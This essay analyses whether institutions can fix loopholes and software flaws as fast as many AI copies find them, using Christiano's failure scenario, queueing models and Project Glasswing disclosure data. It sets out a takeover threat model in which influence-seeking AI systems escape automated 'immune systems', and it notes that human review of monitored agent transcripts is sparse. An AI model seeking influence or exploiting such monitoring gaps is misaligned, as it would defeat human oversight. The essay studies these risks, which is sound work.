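# Can Institutions Fix Gaps as Fast as Many AI Copies Find Them?

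## How fast gaps are found and how fast they are fixed

A gap is a way to satisfy a measure, rule or safeguard without delivering what the people who set it up wanted. Rules always have gaps, and institutions keep working because someone notices the ones that matter and closes them. Suppose an online shop opens on 1 February with £10 off every customer's first order, and its software identifies first orders by email address. On 1 March a customer discovers that she can get the discount again by using a new email address. She posts the trick on a bargain-hunting forum, and by 5 March two thousand people are using it. The shop's accountant notices the unusual discount total on 15 March. The managers spend a week arguing over whether to scrap the offer or tie it to the delivery address, and the programmers need another week to build the new check, which goes live on 29 March.

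Four lengths of time describe this episode. The find time runs from the moment a gap exists until someone first finds it, here 28 days. The spread time runs from that first find until many others use the gap, here four days. The fix time is what the institution needs to notice the gap, agree on a remedy and enforce it. The shop took fourteen days to notice the gap, seven to argue about a remedy and seven to build it. The exposure window is the period when people are using the gap and the fix is not yet in force, here 1 March to 29 March. A short spread time means that two thousand people, instead of one, exploit the gap for most of that window, but it doesn't make the window longer. If an employee had found the gap by chance in February, the shop could have closed it with no exposure window.

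AI models change these times unevenly. A company can run thousands of copies, called instances, of one model at once. They all share the same weights, the learned numbers that determine the model's behaviour. Instances can search in parallel and pass on what they find within seconds, so find time and spread time can shrink a lot, but people still spend much of the fix time noticing problems and reaching agreement.

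### Christiano's argument and its critics

In *What failure looks like*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2019) describes how the ordinary cycle of repair could stop working. He distinguishes goals that can be measured quickly from goals that can't. A campaign that wants to persuade Bob to vote for Alice can try many pitches and keep the ones that work. Trial and error is much less useful for helping Bob work out whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants, because no quick measurement shows whether the help succeeded. Machine learning largely consists of trying things and doing more of what scores well, so Christiano expects it to make persuasion much stronger and to do far less for Bob's judgment.

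When a goal is hard to measure, institutions use a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people want. For example, they judge value to customers by profit, and good policing by a low number of complaints. A strong enough search for ways to improve a proxy will find some that don't serve the goal. A police force can reduce complaints by suppressing them and hiding its own failures.

Christiano thinks people will cope for a while by recognising the problem, improving the proxy and adding ad hoc restrictions, much as the shop did. But as the system grows more complex, repairing it becomes too hard for human reasoning, and people hand the work over to a process that also learns by trial and error. That process is also scored on something easy to measure, so the same kind of gap appears in the repair process. In the end, large attempts at repair run into "the collective optimization of millions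 of optimizers pursuing simple goals."

Each part of the fix time gets worse in this story. Noticing fails because there may never be a clear moment when everyone can see that things have gone wrong. Agreement is hard because people really do get richer for a while, and informed people can honestly disagree about whether the situation is bad. Enforcement is harder because a state that slows down falls behind its rivals economically and militarily. Christiano went further in a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP, saying that eventually nobody can roll the changes back because almost all of the "people" doing anything in the world (he put the word in quotation marks) don't want that. In a later talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, he pictured a world in which very few humans understand the most important domains, which is a reason to expect noticing to fail first.

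Institutions could automate the repairs, but the second half of Christiano's post gives a reason to worry about this. He is concerned about AI systems that do well in training because doing well is a good way to gain influence. He argues that efforts to suppress such systems, which he calls immune systems, work only while the suppressor understands more than the system it is trying to suppress. Once that requires automation, the immune system comes under the same pressure to seek influence.

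In the comments, Christiano wrote that his post describes the most probable way of failing, but that in his median outcome people solve intent alignment (getting AI systems to try to do what their users want) well enough to avoid catastrophe. Carl Shulman, another researcher commenting on the post, doubted that the slow middle stage would last. He argued that people with fairly well-aligned AI would immediately use it to build better-aligned AI and to undo things like click-maximising manipulation on Facebook. If they had already lost the power to undo such things, he argued, they would go on to lose nearly all control. Christiano agreed that the stage might look brief to an onlooker, but still thought the last chances to act would come during it.

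In *Critiquing "What failure looks like"*, a LessWrong post from the end of the 2010s, the user Grue_Slinky raises an objection from historical precedent. In the late 1940s the mathematician George Dantzig invented the simplex algorithm, an efficient method for solving linear optimisation problems. He used it to plan his own diet and told his wife to serve whatever the computer recommended. The first answer included 500 gallons of vinegar. Dantzig struck vinegar off the list of foods, and the next answer called for 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more rounds he gave up and ate a common-sense diet. On this view, people always apply new methods too widely at first, but they quickly notice where the methods give silly answers and stop, just as computers did not make anyone forget about love or justice.

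One commenter replied that Christiano's scenario has no historical precedent, because in it AI is responsible for a very large share of the economy, perhaps over 90%. Another pointed out that early algorithms only gave advice, which people could ignore, so exploring with them carried almost no risk, while the systems Christiano has in mind act on their own and can do damage before anyone looks. The second reply seems right to me as far as it goes, but the diet story also supports the objection less than it first appears to. Dantzig noticed the problems, decided on repairs and enforced them himself before he had eaten anything, so his fix time was about as short as possible. None of his repairs worked, though, and he ended up dropping the measure altogether, which he could do because nothing else depended on it.

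Grue_Slinky also saw no sign of the problem, despite all the machine learning already in use. That was years before any company ran tens of thousands of AI agents at once, so the point is now somewhat weaker. A further objection has held up better: there is no clear reason why ease of measurement should matter more than other difficulties in machine learning, such as working with little data or learning causes. When a commenter on the original post raised a similar point, Christiano agreed that this is not a necessary feature of advanced AI. He was describing what he thought most likely to go wrong with methods that try many things and do more of what works.

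John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, drew on Christiano's post for his essay *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*. Engineers in most fields try a design, see what goes wrong and try again. Wentworth argues that if this process works for AI, humanity probably survives anyway, so people who want to reduce the risk should focus on the cases where it fails.

Most of Wentworth's examples are about noticing problems. A software executive pays developers to reduce the error messages on a dashboard, so they stop their programs from reporting errors, and the customers' experience slowly gets worse unnoticed. Leaded petrol made engines run smoothly, but a test would have needed decades and a large scale to reveal the harm. Wentworth thinks that reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method in which people rate a model's outputs and the model learns to produce what they rate highly,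 resembles the executive's scheme because it fixes some problems and makes the rest harder to see.

One critic called the argument a false dichotomy, because a technique can partly fix a problem and partly hide it, and whether the net effect is enough is an open question. Wentworth answered that customers and engineers already do the easy iterations, so extra research on them matters only in a narrow range of cases of middling difficulty. The critic thought that range was much wider. I find another commenter's restatement of the problem more useful than either position. Iteration may well reach a solution eventually, but a deadline limits the number of rounds. If a round of repair takes six weeks and the deadline is two years away, there is time for about 17 rounds. The problem also changes during that time as the AI systems become more capable.

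### How much faster many copies search

Suppose N searchers work independently, and each finds a given gap at an average rate r. The chance that one searcher has found nothing after time t is e^(−rt), so the chance that all N have found nothing is e^(−Nrt), and the average wait for the first find is 1/(N×r). If one searcher takes a year on average (8,760 hours), the average wait for the first find is about 9 hours with a thousand searchers and about 18 minutes with 30,000.

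The real gain is smaller because copies of one model are not independent. They share blind spots, for example. If there is a 60% chance that a model can find a particular gap at all, a million copies of it still have at most a 60% chance of finding it. Two models with unrelated blind spots, each with that 60% chance, have up to an 84% chance between them.

Copies also repeat each other's work. If one of 100 possible tricks works and each takes an hour to try, a lone searcher needs about 50 hours on average. A hundred copies need one hour if they divide the list between them, but still about 50 if they all try the tricks in the same order. In practice, randomness in the models' outputs and differences in their instructions spread the copies out somewhat. If every copy picked its first trick at random, there would be about a 63% chance that at least one succeeded in the first hour. Copies that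 can exchange notes do better, because they can divide up the list. How much copies of current models overlap in what they find has to be measured, and it probably varies a lot with the task.

The overlap also affects spread time. If one copy can find a gap, copies used by other people probably can too, so an exploit can spread through rediscovery (a second party independently finding the same gap) without any communication. An institution can use the overlap by running the same model against its own draft rule before the rule takes effect, which gives it a fairly good preview of what everyone else's copies will find.

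The companies that build the models already run many copies at once. In August 2026, Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents, meaning instances that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools, doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time. That figure comes from CNA's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a report on the company's post *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The available figures for OpenAI are per person. By mid-October, over two thirds of its researchers ran at least 4 agents at once, and over 10% ran at least 16, according to the Russian news site ixbt.com in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the median researcher's use reached $2,400 a day at list prices in October, up 62%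 in a month. Use outside the laboratories is lighter. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that more than 10% of users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, manage three or more agents at once at some point each week.

Nearly all of these agents are doing ordinary work. For a given rule, the relevant N is the number of instances with some reason to get around it, which is much smaller than the total. However, an agent can also come across a gap while trying to finish something else.

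### The backlog

When gaps are found at a steady rate and the institution fixes them at the same rate, the number of open gaps equals the number found per week times the average number of weeks each stays open (Little's law). If 10 gaps are found each week and each stays open for 6 weeks, 60 are open at any time. If AI copies raise the number found to 100 a week and each gap still stays open for 6 weeks, 600 are open. To get back to 60, the institution would have to cut its fix time to about four days.

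The fix time won't stay at 6 weeks, though, because the same staff have to handle the extra finds. Suppose an institution can repair 10 gaps a week. In the simplest queueing model, where finds and repairs happen at random moments, a gap stays open for an average of 1/(capacity − finds) weeks. That is about a day and a half at 5 finds a week, one week at 9, and ten weeks at 9.9. So when an institution is already close to capacity, a 10% rise in finds can make gaps stay open ten times as long. Above 10 finds a week, the backlog grows for as long as the finds keep coming. At 12 a week, it grows by 2 every week and reaches 104 after a year.

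The gaps may eventually run out. If a rule has a fixed number of gaps, fewer remain as people close them, and finding them faster only means the work happens sooner. Whether they run out depends on how many new gaps the repairs create. If each repair opens half a new gap on average, each original gap takes two repairs in total (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 and so on), but if each repair opens one new gap, the work never ends. Christiano's claim about growing complexity implies that the number of new gaps per repair rises over time, and I don't know of a good general estimate of that number.

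Institutions also choose which cases to look at. Anthropic passes every action of its internal agents through an automated monitor before the action runs. In August the monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or over 21,000 in total. A separate system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review, and about 50 of those go to humans, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. If a person needed ten minutes for each flagged transcript, reading all of them would take more than 400 full-time reviewers, so Anthropic lets software choose the one in 2,000 that a person sees. This is sensible given the volume, but it is also an early form of the step Christiano worried about, because reviewers will miss any serious case that the software ranks too low.

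### Why agreement is harder to speed up

Copies can also shorten parts of the fix time by watching for odd patterns, drafting a remedy and writing the code for it. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, speeding up one part of a job can never save more than the time that part took. If software cut the shop's time for noticing the gap and building the fix to zero, the seven days of argument would remain. The fix would be at most four times faster, while the search could be a thousand times faster. The Decoder reported that something similar has already happened at Anthropic, where human code review has become the bottleneck.

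Adding parties also slows an agreement that needs everyone's consent, because it has to wait for the slowest party, whereas adding searchers speeds up a search, which ends when the first one succeeds. If ten offices each take a month on average to approve a change, working independently and at the same time, the last approval arrives after about 2.9 months (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on up to 1/10). Giving each office a thousand AI assistants may shorten its month, but only by the time spent on analysis. Often most of the month is spent waiting for a meeting, hearing objections from people who stand to lose, or settling what the rule was for.

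Some of the delay in fixing gaps is deliberate. Anthropic conceded in *When AI builds itself* that even an AI that improves itself could not hold elections sooner than a constitution dictates, a point The Next Web also reported in *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Institutions require themselves to consult before they act because a bad rule harms people who did nothing wrong, whereas a failed search for a gap wastes only a little computing time.

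Institutions can reach some agreements in advance. The shop's managers could have had their argument in January and given one person the power to suspend any offer immediately. The exposure window would then have ended on 15 March, when the accountant spotted the problem, two weeks sooner than it did. Some offers that nobody was abusing would also have been suspended.

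## AI-found software flaws and the queue for repairs

The software industry agreed on deadlines in advance, as the shop's managers could have done. Someone who finds a security flaw reports it privately to the people who maintain the program and, by convention, publishes nothing for 90 days. If the maintainers release a patch (a corrected version of the code) sooner, the finder usually waits about 45 days after that, so that users can install it before attackers learn the details. The deadline puts pressure on maintainers who would rather ignore the report. This system works as long as people find flaws slowly enough for maintainers to repair them.

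On 7 April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company considered too good at finding flaws for general release. About 50 partners used it on their own software, while Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, programs whose code anyone may read and reuse. Much of the internet runs on such projects, and volunteers maintain many of them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, reports that the partners had found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity. Several partners were finding bugs over ten times faster than before.

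### Where a flaw waits

For an open-source project, Claude produces a candidate, which is a crash or a suspected flaw that nobody has checked. One of six outside security firms tries to reproduce it and judges how severe it is. If the flaw is real and nobody has fixed it, the maintainers get a detailed report. If they agree with it, they write and release a patch. Some maintainers ask for everything at once, and Anthropic sends them candidates that no outside firm has reviewed.

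Anthropic (2026) publishes a count for each step on a dashboard. The table compares the first edition, from 22 May, with the 2 November edition.

| Step | 22 May | 2 November | What the count includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 | Every distinct crash or suspected flaw, before any check |
| Reviewed | 1,900 | 6,376 | Candidates that outside firms have examined |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 | 6,009 | Also duplicates, and flaws that maintainers won't fix |
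| Reported after review | 467 | 1,862 | Reports that may lead to a patch |
| Reported without review | 1,129 | 3,225 | May contain false alarms |
| All reports | 1,596 | 5,087 | The two rows above added together |
| Acknowledged | 1,451 | 3,635 | Reports to which maintainers have replied |
| Patched | 97 | 629 | Fixes that maintainers released after the report |

Anthropic describes the flaws in the row for all reports as "disclosed." Coopersmith (2026) pointed out to a security mailing list, in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, that this means Anthropic has told the maintainers, and the public still knows nothing about most of the flaws.

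The largest backlog is at the start of the queue. By November, about 28,000 candidates had reached neither an outside firm nor a maintainer, up from about 20,000 in May. Over that period, Claude produced roughly 640 new candidates a week and the firms reviewed roughly 190. At that rate, the firms would need almost three years to clear the backlog even if Claude found nothing more.

Reports are also piling up with the maintainers. In May they held about 1,500 for which Anthropic knew of no patch, and in November about 4,460. They released around 23 patches a week in between, and at that rate the November backlog would take almost four years to clear. That is an overestimate, because some reports will never need a patch and Anthropic misses some patches. The share of reports that maintainers had replied to also fell, from 91% in May to 71% in November.

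On its dashboard, Anthropic describes human review as the step that limits the rate. In *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (October 2026), the company said it remained "bottlenecked on our human capacity" to check what its models find. Flaws can also wait after they are confirmed. In May, Anthropic had passed on 530 confirmed flaws of high or critical severity and still held another 827. Some maintainers had asked it to slow down because they needed more time to design patches.

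In the May update, Anthropic gave three reasons for the small number of patches. Most reports were still well inside the 90-day window, some maintainers had probably fixed flaws without announcing it, and the people doing the repairs already had too much work. The 90-day window no longer explains much, because it ended in August for everything reported by 22 May. Even if all 629 patches recorded by November had gone to that first batch of 1,596 reports, nearly 1,000 would still lack a patch, though some of those may be duplicates.

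Anthropic also said that high- or critical-severity flaws take two weeks to patch on average. That average can only include patched flaws, which in May meant 75 of the 530. Flaws that take longer to patch will raise the average once they are fixed, and any that are never fixed will be left out of it.

### Public, duplicate and fixed

VulnCheck, a vendor that sells data about security flaws, sees the same figures as a failure. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), VulnCheck researcher Patrick Garrity counted 37,966 findings, of which Anthropic had made 7,349 public and marked 217 as fixed. He also counted 1,654 duplicates and 419 findings that Anthropic had withdrawn. He noted that Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes since September.

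The number 7,349 comes from a ledger that Anthropic keeps beside the dashboard. Most entries are only partly public, because the project's name and the type of flaw stay hidden until the disclosure window closes. Each entry holds a hash, a string of characters computed from the full description of the flaw. Nobody can work back from the hash to the description, but once Anthropic publishes the description, anyone can use the hash to check that it hasn't changed. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) gives the remaining groups in the ledger, which are 4,866 reports that maintainers have received and not visibly fixed and 193 that Anthropic has yet to send.

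The glossary in Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that turned out to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings. Garrity instead took the rise in duplicates, from 2 in September to more than 1,600, as a sign that other people were finding and fixing the flaws while Anthropic held on to them. By the glossary's definition, more than a fifth of the ledger records Claude finding the same bug more than once, which is the overlap to expect when copies of similar models search the same code. Some of these duplicates reached maintainers. In October Anthropic said it had sent out nearly 5,000 unreviewed reports. By November, after it stopped counting duplicates and some withdrawn findings, the figure was 3,225.

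The ledger's count of 217 patches is almost certainly too low. On the same day, Anthropic's dashboard showed 629. The company hasn't explained the difference, but it updates the ledger rarely and in bulk, and it unseals an entry only when the disclosure window closes, which can be weeks after the patch. Two months earlier, Garrity had found a similar mismatch, with 421 patches on the dashboard and 202 in the ledger. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) suspected that AI had helped to keep the ledger and that nobody had reviewed it properly, which could also be true.

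Even 629 may be an undercount. When maintainers fix a flaw without publishing an advisory, Anthropic has to scan for the patch with Claude. Anthropic also leaves out flaws that somebody patched before its report arrived. Garrity traced 442 entries in the CVE catalogue, the public register of known flaws, to Anthropic. The real number of repairs is therefore probably several hundred and possibly more. That is still a small share of the 5,087 reports, so the main point of the criticism holds.

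He also doubted the proportion of reviewed findings that Anthropic calls real, which rose from 90.8% to 94.2% while duplicates and withdrawals accumulated. Both can happen because Anthropic counts a duplicate as a real flaw. The percentage measures how rarely Claude reports a flaw that doesn't exist, and it is of little use for judging how much of maintainers' time the reports deserve. Anthropic itself calls the number of patches a more reliable measure of impact.

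In June, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) complained more bluntly in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that there was "something fishy about the data" because almost nothing had been patched. He also objected that Anthropic released no details and asked for trust. Overloaded maintainers are most of the reason so little had been patched. The ledger partly answers the objection about trust, since Anthropic can't quietly rewrite a finding after publishing its hash, but outsiders still can't judge the thousands of entries that remain sealed. Schneier also denied that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do, and a reader of his blog replied that nobody could know this without the missing data.

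It is unclear how much the backlog matters. Garrity's 442 flaws make up about 0.5% of the 93,450 added to the CVE catalogue in 2026, and attackers are known to have used only two of the 442. Most of what Claude finds may be of little use to attackers. Secrecy and patching may also have worked for these flaws, which were included only because they reached a public record. The data can't distinguish between these explanations, and it excludes the 28,000 unchecked candidates.

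### The people at the end of the queue

Curl, a program for transferring data that runs inside a huge number of other products, illustrates the quality of the reports that projects receive. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, ended curl's bug bounty, which paid for reports of flaws, on 31 January 2026. Stenberg (2026), in *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, called this an attempt to reduce "terror reporting". According to the project's notice, quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, the money gave people too strong a reason to make problems up. Google also suspended its open-source reward programme from October 2026.

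Removing the reward did not stop the reports. The Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* says that by June they were arriving at twice the rate of a year earlier. In *Daniel's week*, October 24, 2026, Stenberg (2026) writes that he sat down to catch up on a Saturday in October, and about ten new reports a day came in over that weekend and the days after. He spent most of the week on them.

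By this time the reports were often good, which made the problem harder. A maintainer can dismiss an invented flaw but has to answer a real one. Curl can't ignore minor flaws either, because the CVE system allows appeals, and if curl declines to register a true flaw, someone else will. Reports to OpenSSL, the encryption library behind much of the web's secure traffic, have improved in the same way. In Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026), Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation called the AI reports of about 18 months earlier "appalling" but found Anthropic's recent ones as good as those from people, and sometimes better. He especially valued reports with a working exploit, since an engineer can confirm those immediately.

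Curl responded by handling low- and medium-severity flaws in public from 26 October, so that anyone can help assess the report and check the repair. It keeps only high and critical ones private. More than 90% of submissions over the past few years fell below high severity. Stenberg (2026) admits in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that this gives attackers slightly more time, at the expense of curl's users, and sees no way to avoid it. Curl accepted a longer exposure window for small gaps to keep its fix time for large ones under control.

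He hopes that public scrutiny will also catch bad repairs. Whenever curl announces a batch of flaws and fixes, people immediately use AI models to look for similar mistakes or for something the fixes missed. A repair now leads to a new search of the surrounding code, so more gaps turn up for each one closed.

Meanwhile, Anthropic had begun offering a free service, described in *OSS Scanner* (2026), that scans a project and sends its maintainers the results without human review. Anthropic intended it for projects that already keep up with verified reports. Curl hardly did, but it joined because Anthropic had recently found a high-severity flaw in it. Joining was a change of heart for Stenberg. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), he had described how five supposedly confirmed flaws were reduced to one, and he thought the excitement about Mythos was mostly marketing.

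On 5 November curl received a single automated email reporting 45 flaws. Stenberg posted them as 45 public entries over several days to avoid overwhelming his colleagues. According to *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026), the team confirmed five as security flaws, all of low severity, and 36 as real bugs that it judged to have no security consequence. Of the other four, three were not bugs and one recommended a change that would have created the flaw it warned about. Nearly two weeks after the email, eleven of the bugs still needed fixing.

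These results look much worse than those from Anthropic's own test of the scanner, in which professional testers checked 97 findings and rejected only one as invalid. Another eleven were real but already known. However, the testers checked findings that Claude had rated high or critical, while 44 of curl's 45 were rated low. Curl had also just raised its threshold for calling anything a flaw. Stenberg concluded that the reports were of high quality but used the word "vulnerability" far too readily.

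Much of the delay comes from this disagreement about what counts as a gap. Claude and the outside firms gave the same severity rating to 88% of the findings that both had assessed. Among findings that both Claude and a maintainer had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. An outside firm can confirm that a sequence of commands crashes a program, but the maintainers know whether any real application would issue that sequence. Many of the flaws reported to curl depend on combinations of options that Stenberg thinks nobody will use.

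Software can shorten the other parts of the repair. Claude attached proposed patches to many of its curl reports, and a few were almost exactly right. More often, somebody had to work through an overlong report and write the fix. Some fixes are tiny, such as the four lines that repaired a remotely exploitable flaw in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most servers. In August Anthropic committed $35 million in credits for open-source security work, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026). Credits buy more model output, which helps with drafting and testing, but the maintainers' judgement remains as scarce as before.

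### Organisations that repair their own code

Microsoft used to fix about 100 flaws in a normal month. It fixed nearly 1,000 in September 2026 and more than 1,400 in October, and it credits AI-driven bug hunting for the increase, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (23 October 2026). Its total for the year had passed 4,000 with two months left. Customers' administrators still have to test and install the fixes, also under time pressure.

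Mozilla had a similar jump on a smaller scale. It found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as in version 148, when it used an older Claude model. Companies using Anthropic's commercial scanning tool patched more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks. Anthropic had been scanning open-source projects since February, and by 22 May their maintainers had released 97 patches for the flaws it reported.

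Anthropic attributes the gap to ownership. A company that scans its own code can fix what it finds without contacting anyone else, whereas an open-source fix usually depends on volunteers and a private exchange of reports. A company can also reassign paid engineers, and its managers can decide by themselves which flaws matter. People still have to agree on a fix, but they all work for the same employer. These successes are strong evidence that repair can grow tenfold within months, but weaker evidence that it has kept up with discovery, because a count of fixes doesn't include the known flaws still waiting. Microsoft's backlog may be larger than it was a year ago.

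Firefox also provides limited evidence on whether flaws run out. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, told Anthropic that every round of scanning had left fewer and subtler bugs, which fits the hopeful case in which repairs shrink a limited stock. In the same statement, which appears in Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), he said that the newest model roughly doubled its predecessor's results. A new model can find many flaws in a code base where the previous one found few, so a team that catches up may have to do so again with each release.

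### What secrecy is worth when others are searching

People who keep a flaw quiet for 90 days are counting on nobody else finding it in the meantime, but others sometimes do. The OpenSSH team, whose software administrators use to log in to remote machines, has said that other people independently found flaws that AI tools had already identified. Garrity's September review found 18 flaws in Anthropic's ledger that somebody had patched before Anthropic reported them. An earlier VulnCheck post described an OpenSSL flaw that the security firm AISLE had found, and supplied a fix for, well before Anthropic reported it. Stenberg now expects this kind of overlap, and wrote that if curl had not asked for the scan, somebody else would probably have found the same 45 problems and sent them in.

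Overlap between models makes this more likely. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2, released in November, on 1,829 flaws that were already public, and it rediscovered 89.6% of them. Opus 5.5, a weaker model, found 81.3% with its safeguards off, so both models must have found at least about 71% of the set. Some of these flaws may have been in the models' training data, so the overlap on unknown flaws could be lower. But an unnamed security firm told Anthropic that one in six of the confirmed bugs Mythos 5.2 found had been missed by every other leading model the firm tried, so each of the remaining five in six was found by at least one of those models.

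In mid-October OpenAI ran an unreleased model over the Linux kernel for ten days. It found 2,300 candidate bugs, reproduced 1,700 and built 948 working exploits that give an ordinary user full control of a machine, for about $1,300 each. During those ten days other contributors patched more than 100 other kernel flaws of the same kind, and about 300 more were under public discussion, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) of 6 November. These flaws were different from OpenAI's, so they don't prove that separate searchers find the same bugs, but they show that many others are searching the same code.

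If the chance that someone else finds a particular flaw is 2% a month, there is about a 94% chance that it is still secret after three months. At 30% a month, that falls to about 34%. Nobody has measured the true figure well, and many of the people who rediscover flaws are defenders who report them. But publishing an unpatched flaw is certain to inform every attacker, so it still makes sense to keep a serious flaw quiet while somebody is working on the patch. The case for keeping quiet is much weaker when nobody is repairing the flaw, which is true of most of Anthropic's 28,000 unchecked candidates.

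Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* shortens the company's deadlines. From 1 January 2027, Anthropic will aim to publish details 30 days after reporting a critical or high-severity flaw and 45 days after reporting any other, or once a patch is out if that comes sooner. Maintainers who are making progress can ask for another 14 days. Faster rediscovery is a good reason for shorter deadlines, but the average report is waiting longer, and publishing details of an unpatched flaw exposes it to attackers. Anthropic also promises to agree on a pace with a project before sending it large numbers of reports. This protects maintainers but leaves more flaws unreported, and the chance that someone else finds them rises every week.

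## Software attacks against the time it takes to install a patch

Once a software maker releases a patch, attackers can compare the old and new versions of the program, and the differences usually reveal the flaw it fixes. Security researchers call a flaw that already has a patch an n-day. Attackers can still exploit it on each machine until the owner installs the patch. A zero-day is a flaw that attackers use before any patch exists.

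The online shop closed its gap for everyone by changing one program. A software maker can't do that when the program runs on other people's machines, so the fix time also includes however long each owner takes to install the patch. Owners often delay for good reason, because an administrator has to check that the patch doesn't break other programs and then find a time when the system can go down. Administrators also have many patches to install, and Microsoft alone fixed nearly 1,100 flaws in November 2026. Stephen Boyer, co-founder of the security company Bitsight, says in IT Brew's *How cybersecurity pros can handle a tide of AI-discovered vulnerabilities* that security teams "will not and cannot get to everything."

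Some owners have no patch to install. In October 2026 a cyberattack disabled refrigeration systems in French supermarkets, and the manufacturer Danfoss said most of the systems that failed were older models that no longer received patches. Hackaday describes a flaw in Broadcom's WiFi software that dates from 2010 or earlier. Broadcom released an incomplete fix in 2018, and the researcher Quentin Kaiser roughly estimates that more than 1.5 million devices in Belgium are still vulnerable.

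Owners can act quickly when a flaw is well known. In December 2025 attackers began using React2Shell, a flaw in a popular toolkit for building websites, within hours of its publication. The Hacker News' *Weekly Recap* (2025) reports that the Shadowserver Foundation counted 77,664 vulnerable internet addresses on 5 December and 28,964 on 7 December. At that pace the number halves about every 34 hours.

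Most patches get much less attention. Suppose owners patch an ordinary flaw on half of the remaining machines every ten days. An attacker who needs 63 days to build a working exploit finds about 1% of the machines still open, while one who needs four days finds about 76%.

### Time to exploit

Time to exploit is the time from the release of a patch to the first known attack that uses the flaw it fixes. Google's threat-intelligence group measured an average of 63 days in 2018, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. For 2025, *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), the annual report of Google's incident-response firm Mandiant, estimates a mean of minus seven days, which puts the first known attack a week before the patch on average.

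A negative time to exploit means the attack came before the patch. For example, an espionage group that Google suspects of links to China was using a flaw in VMware's vCenter software by early September 2026, more than two months before VMware's owner, Broadcom, released a fix. That flaw's time to exploit is below minus 60 days.

The mean of minus seven days doesn't by itself establish Kutscher's claim that attacks routinely come before the patch, because a few very early attacks can lower the mean a lot. If attackers first use nine flaws five days after each is patched and a tenth flaw 115 days before its patch, the mean is minus seven days, even though nine of the ten patches came out before the attacks. The median, or middle value, would be plus five days.

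The security company Rapid7 measures how long a flaw takes to reach the US government's list of exploited flaws. In its *Threat Landscape Report Infographic*, the median fell from 8.5 days to 5 and the mean from 61 to 28.5. The mean is far above the median because some flaws take far longer than most to reach the list. Rapid7 and Mandiant both find that attacks are coming sooner, and their figures don't contradict each other, because officials may list a flaw some time after the first attack.

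The average time to exploit also includes only flaws that attackers are known to have used, so a figure of minus seven days doesn't mean that the typical patch comes a week too late.

The newest figures are also biased because Mandiant published its report in March 2026, too early to include a flaw that the maker patched in December 2025 and attackers first used the following summer. Such late attacks will raise the average for 2025 as they are discovered. Discoveries of older attacks lower it, and Google warns that its own counts of zero-days change as investigators find past incidents.

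AI probably explains little of the fall to minus seven. Kutscher writes that Mandiant does not consider 2025 a year in which AI directly caused breaches, and he links the early attacks to espionage groups that target network equipment.

Prompt patching still helps when the first attack comes before the patch. In 2025 at least two groups used a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint server before the company had fixed it, and three more began after the patches came out in late July. Owners who installed the patches immediately were exposed to the earlier groups but not to the three later ones. However, a patch doesn't remove an intruder who has already broken in. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026) reports that Charles Carmakal, Mandiant's chief technology officer, made this point in September about flaws in Citrix's NetScaler products and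 advised customers to look for signs of a break-in before upgrading.

### The flaws that attackers use

CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, keeps a public list of flaws that attackers are known to have used. By mid-November 2026, the list included about 200 of the roughly 95,000 flaws catalogued that year, or one in 475, according to Hackaday (2026). Google's figure for January to August is similar, at one in 431.

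Hackaday also reports that VulnCheck, the vendor whose researcher examined Anthropic's ledger, knows of 1,363 exploited flaws among 100,000 published in 2026, or one in 73. That is nearly seven times as many as CISA lists, so the count depends heavily on who is counting and what evidence they accept.

None of these counts includes attacks that nobody detected, so the published shares are best read as minimums. In ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026), Steve Povolny of the security company Exabeam suggests that attackers may be finding many zero-days with AI and keeping them secret because they are valuable. He thinks it more likely that current models are better at attacking known flaws than at finding important new ones.

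Even if attackers exploited ten times as many flaws as CISA lists, they would leave about 98% alone. An administrator who patches in order of release would spend most of their time on flaws that nobody exploits. CISA's list adds about four of the year's flaws a week, against about 2,000 in the full catalogue, so a small team can keep up with the list.

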